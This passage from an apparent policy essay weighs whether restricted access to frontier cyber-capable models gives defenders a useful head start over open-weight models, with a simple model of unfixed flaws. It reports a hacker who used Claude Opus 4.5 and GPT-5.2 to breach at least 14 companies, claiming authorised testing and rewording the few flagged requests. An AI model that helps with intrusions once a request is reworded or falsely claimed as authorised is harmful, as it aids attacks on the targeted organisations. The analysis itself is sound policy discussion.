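But Ee and Kraprayoon assumed that open-weight models were about eight months behind. If *h* is six months, an eight-month head start leaves 40% of flaws open and a five-month one leaves 56%. A national programme to train engineers and send them to hospitals would take far longer than either. It could still be worth starting to prepare hospitals for later models, but the current head start will mostly benefit organisations that already have staff.

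Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the Five Eyes warning to mean that restriction had already failed. Uren's best evidence is the case of a hacker whose files the research group OALABS obtained from a hijacked server. The hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, often giving Claude vague instructions and letting it work out the details. He was also careless, and edited his own CV on the same machine.

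The safeguards barely slowed him down. He claimed to be doing authorised tests, and in more than 1,000 sessions GPT‑5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thinks he could now do the same work with an open-weight model on his own computer. On this view, trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", and governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model as good as Mythos 5 on their own computer.

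For routine break-ins, Uren is probably right. The hacker did not need a restricted model, and nothing providers do with their newest models would stop someone like him from using last year's. Later evidence also supports much of the prediction. By November an open-weight model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than fits on a desk.

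The debate still matters because whether a five-month head start is a success depends on the aim. It doesn't keep an ability from criminals forever, but it does give defenders time to fix software, and Mozilla's 271 fixes show that some defenders can use that time well. Toner's original argument rejects permanent restriction but welcomes delay. Uren's case also undermines part of his conclusion. He argues that a model can't tell legitimate testing from crime by the request alone, which is the providers' reason for checking identities. An identity check would not have revealed the hacker's intent, but it might have made it harder for him to claim that his testing was authorised.

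The Five Eyes warning, with its deadline of months, is consistent with either view. If defenders can do nothing useful in that time, the deadline is a reason to give up on restriction; otherwise it is a reason to hurry. Five months is long enough for an organisation that takes six weeks to install an urgent fix, provided the fix already exists, but not for a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports.

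### Does the head start renew?

When Anthropic reorganised its programmes in October, it promised approved members "new models moving forward" as well as the current ones. It released four versions of Mythos between April and November, on average less than three months apart. This interval is shorter than the open-weight lag, so approved defenders have stayed at least one version ahead of open-weight models. However, not every version adds much. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

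The work does not start afresh with each model, because the unfixed flaws from the last one are still there. The worked example can be extended to show this. Suppose that a new model arrives every *g* months and that each reveals the same number of new flaws. When criminals catch up with one generation, they can find what is left of its flaws and what is left of every earlier generation's. As a multiple of the flaws that one generation reveals, the total is

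2^(−*L*/*h*) / (1 − 2^(−*g*/*h*)).

With a head start of five months and a new model every three months, the total is about 0.27 if *h* is two months and about 1.9 if *h* is six months. In the second case, criminals find nearly two generations' worth of unfixed flaws, even though defenders have had the better model the whole time.

Even this assumes that people fix a constant share of the open flaws, which means they work faster as the backlog grows. A volunteer with ten free hours a week can't do that. If maintainers can fix only a fixed number of flaws each month and new models reveal them faster than that, the backlog grows without limit. Anthropic's open-source programme looked more like this second case between May and November.

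The trend could reverse if old code runs out of serious flaws or if fixing gets faster. Curl's maintainers have confirmed only minor flaws, which suggests that old code may be running out of serious ones, but in Firefox the newer model found ten times as many flaws as the older one. Models can also write and test fixes, and developers can use them to catch mistakes before releasing new code. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually. Until then, someone still has to check that an AI-written fix doesn't break the program, and anyone who runs the software has to test the fix again before installing it. Administrators have good reason not to rush, because a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.
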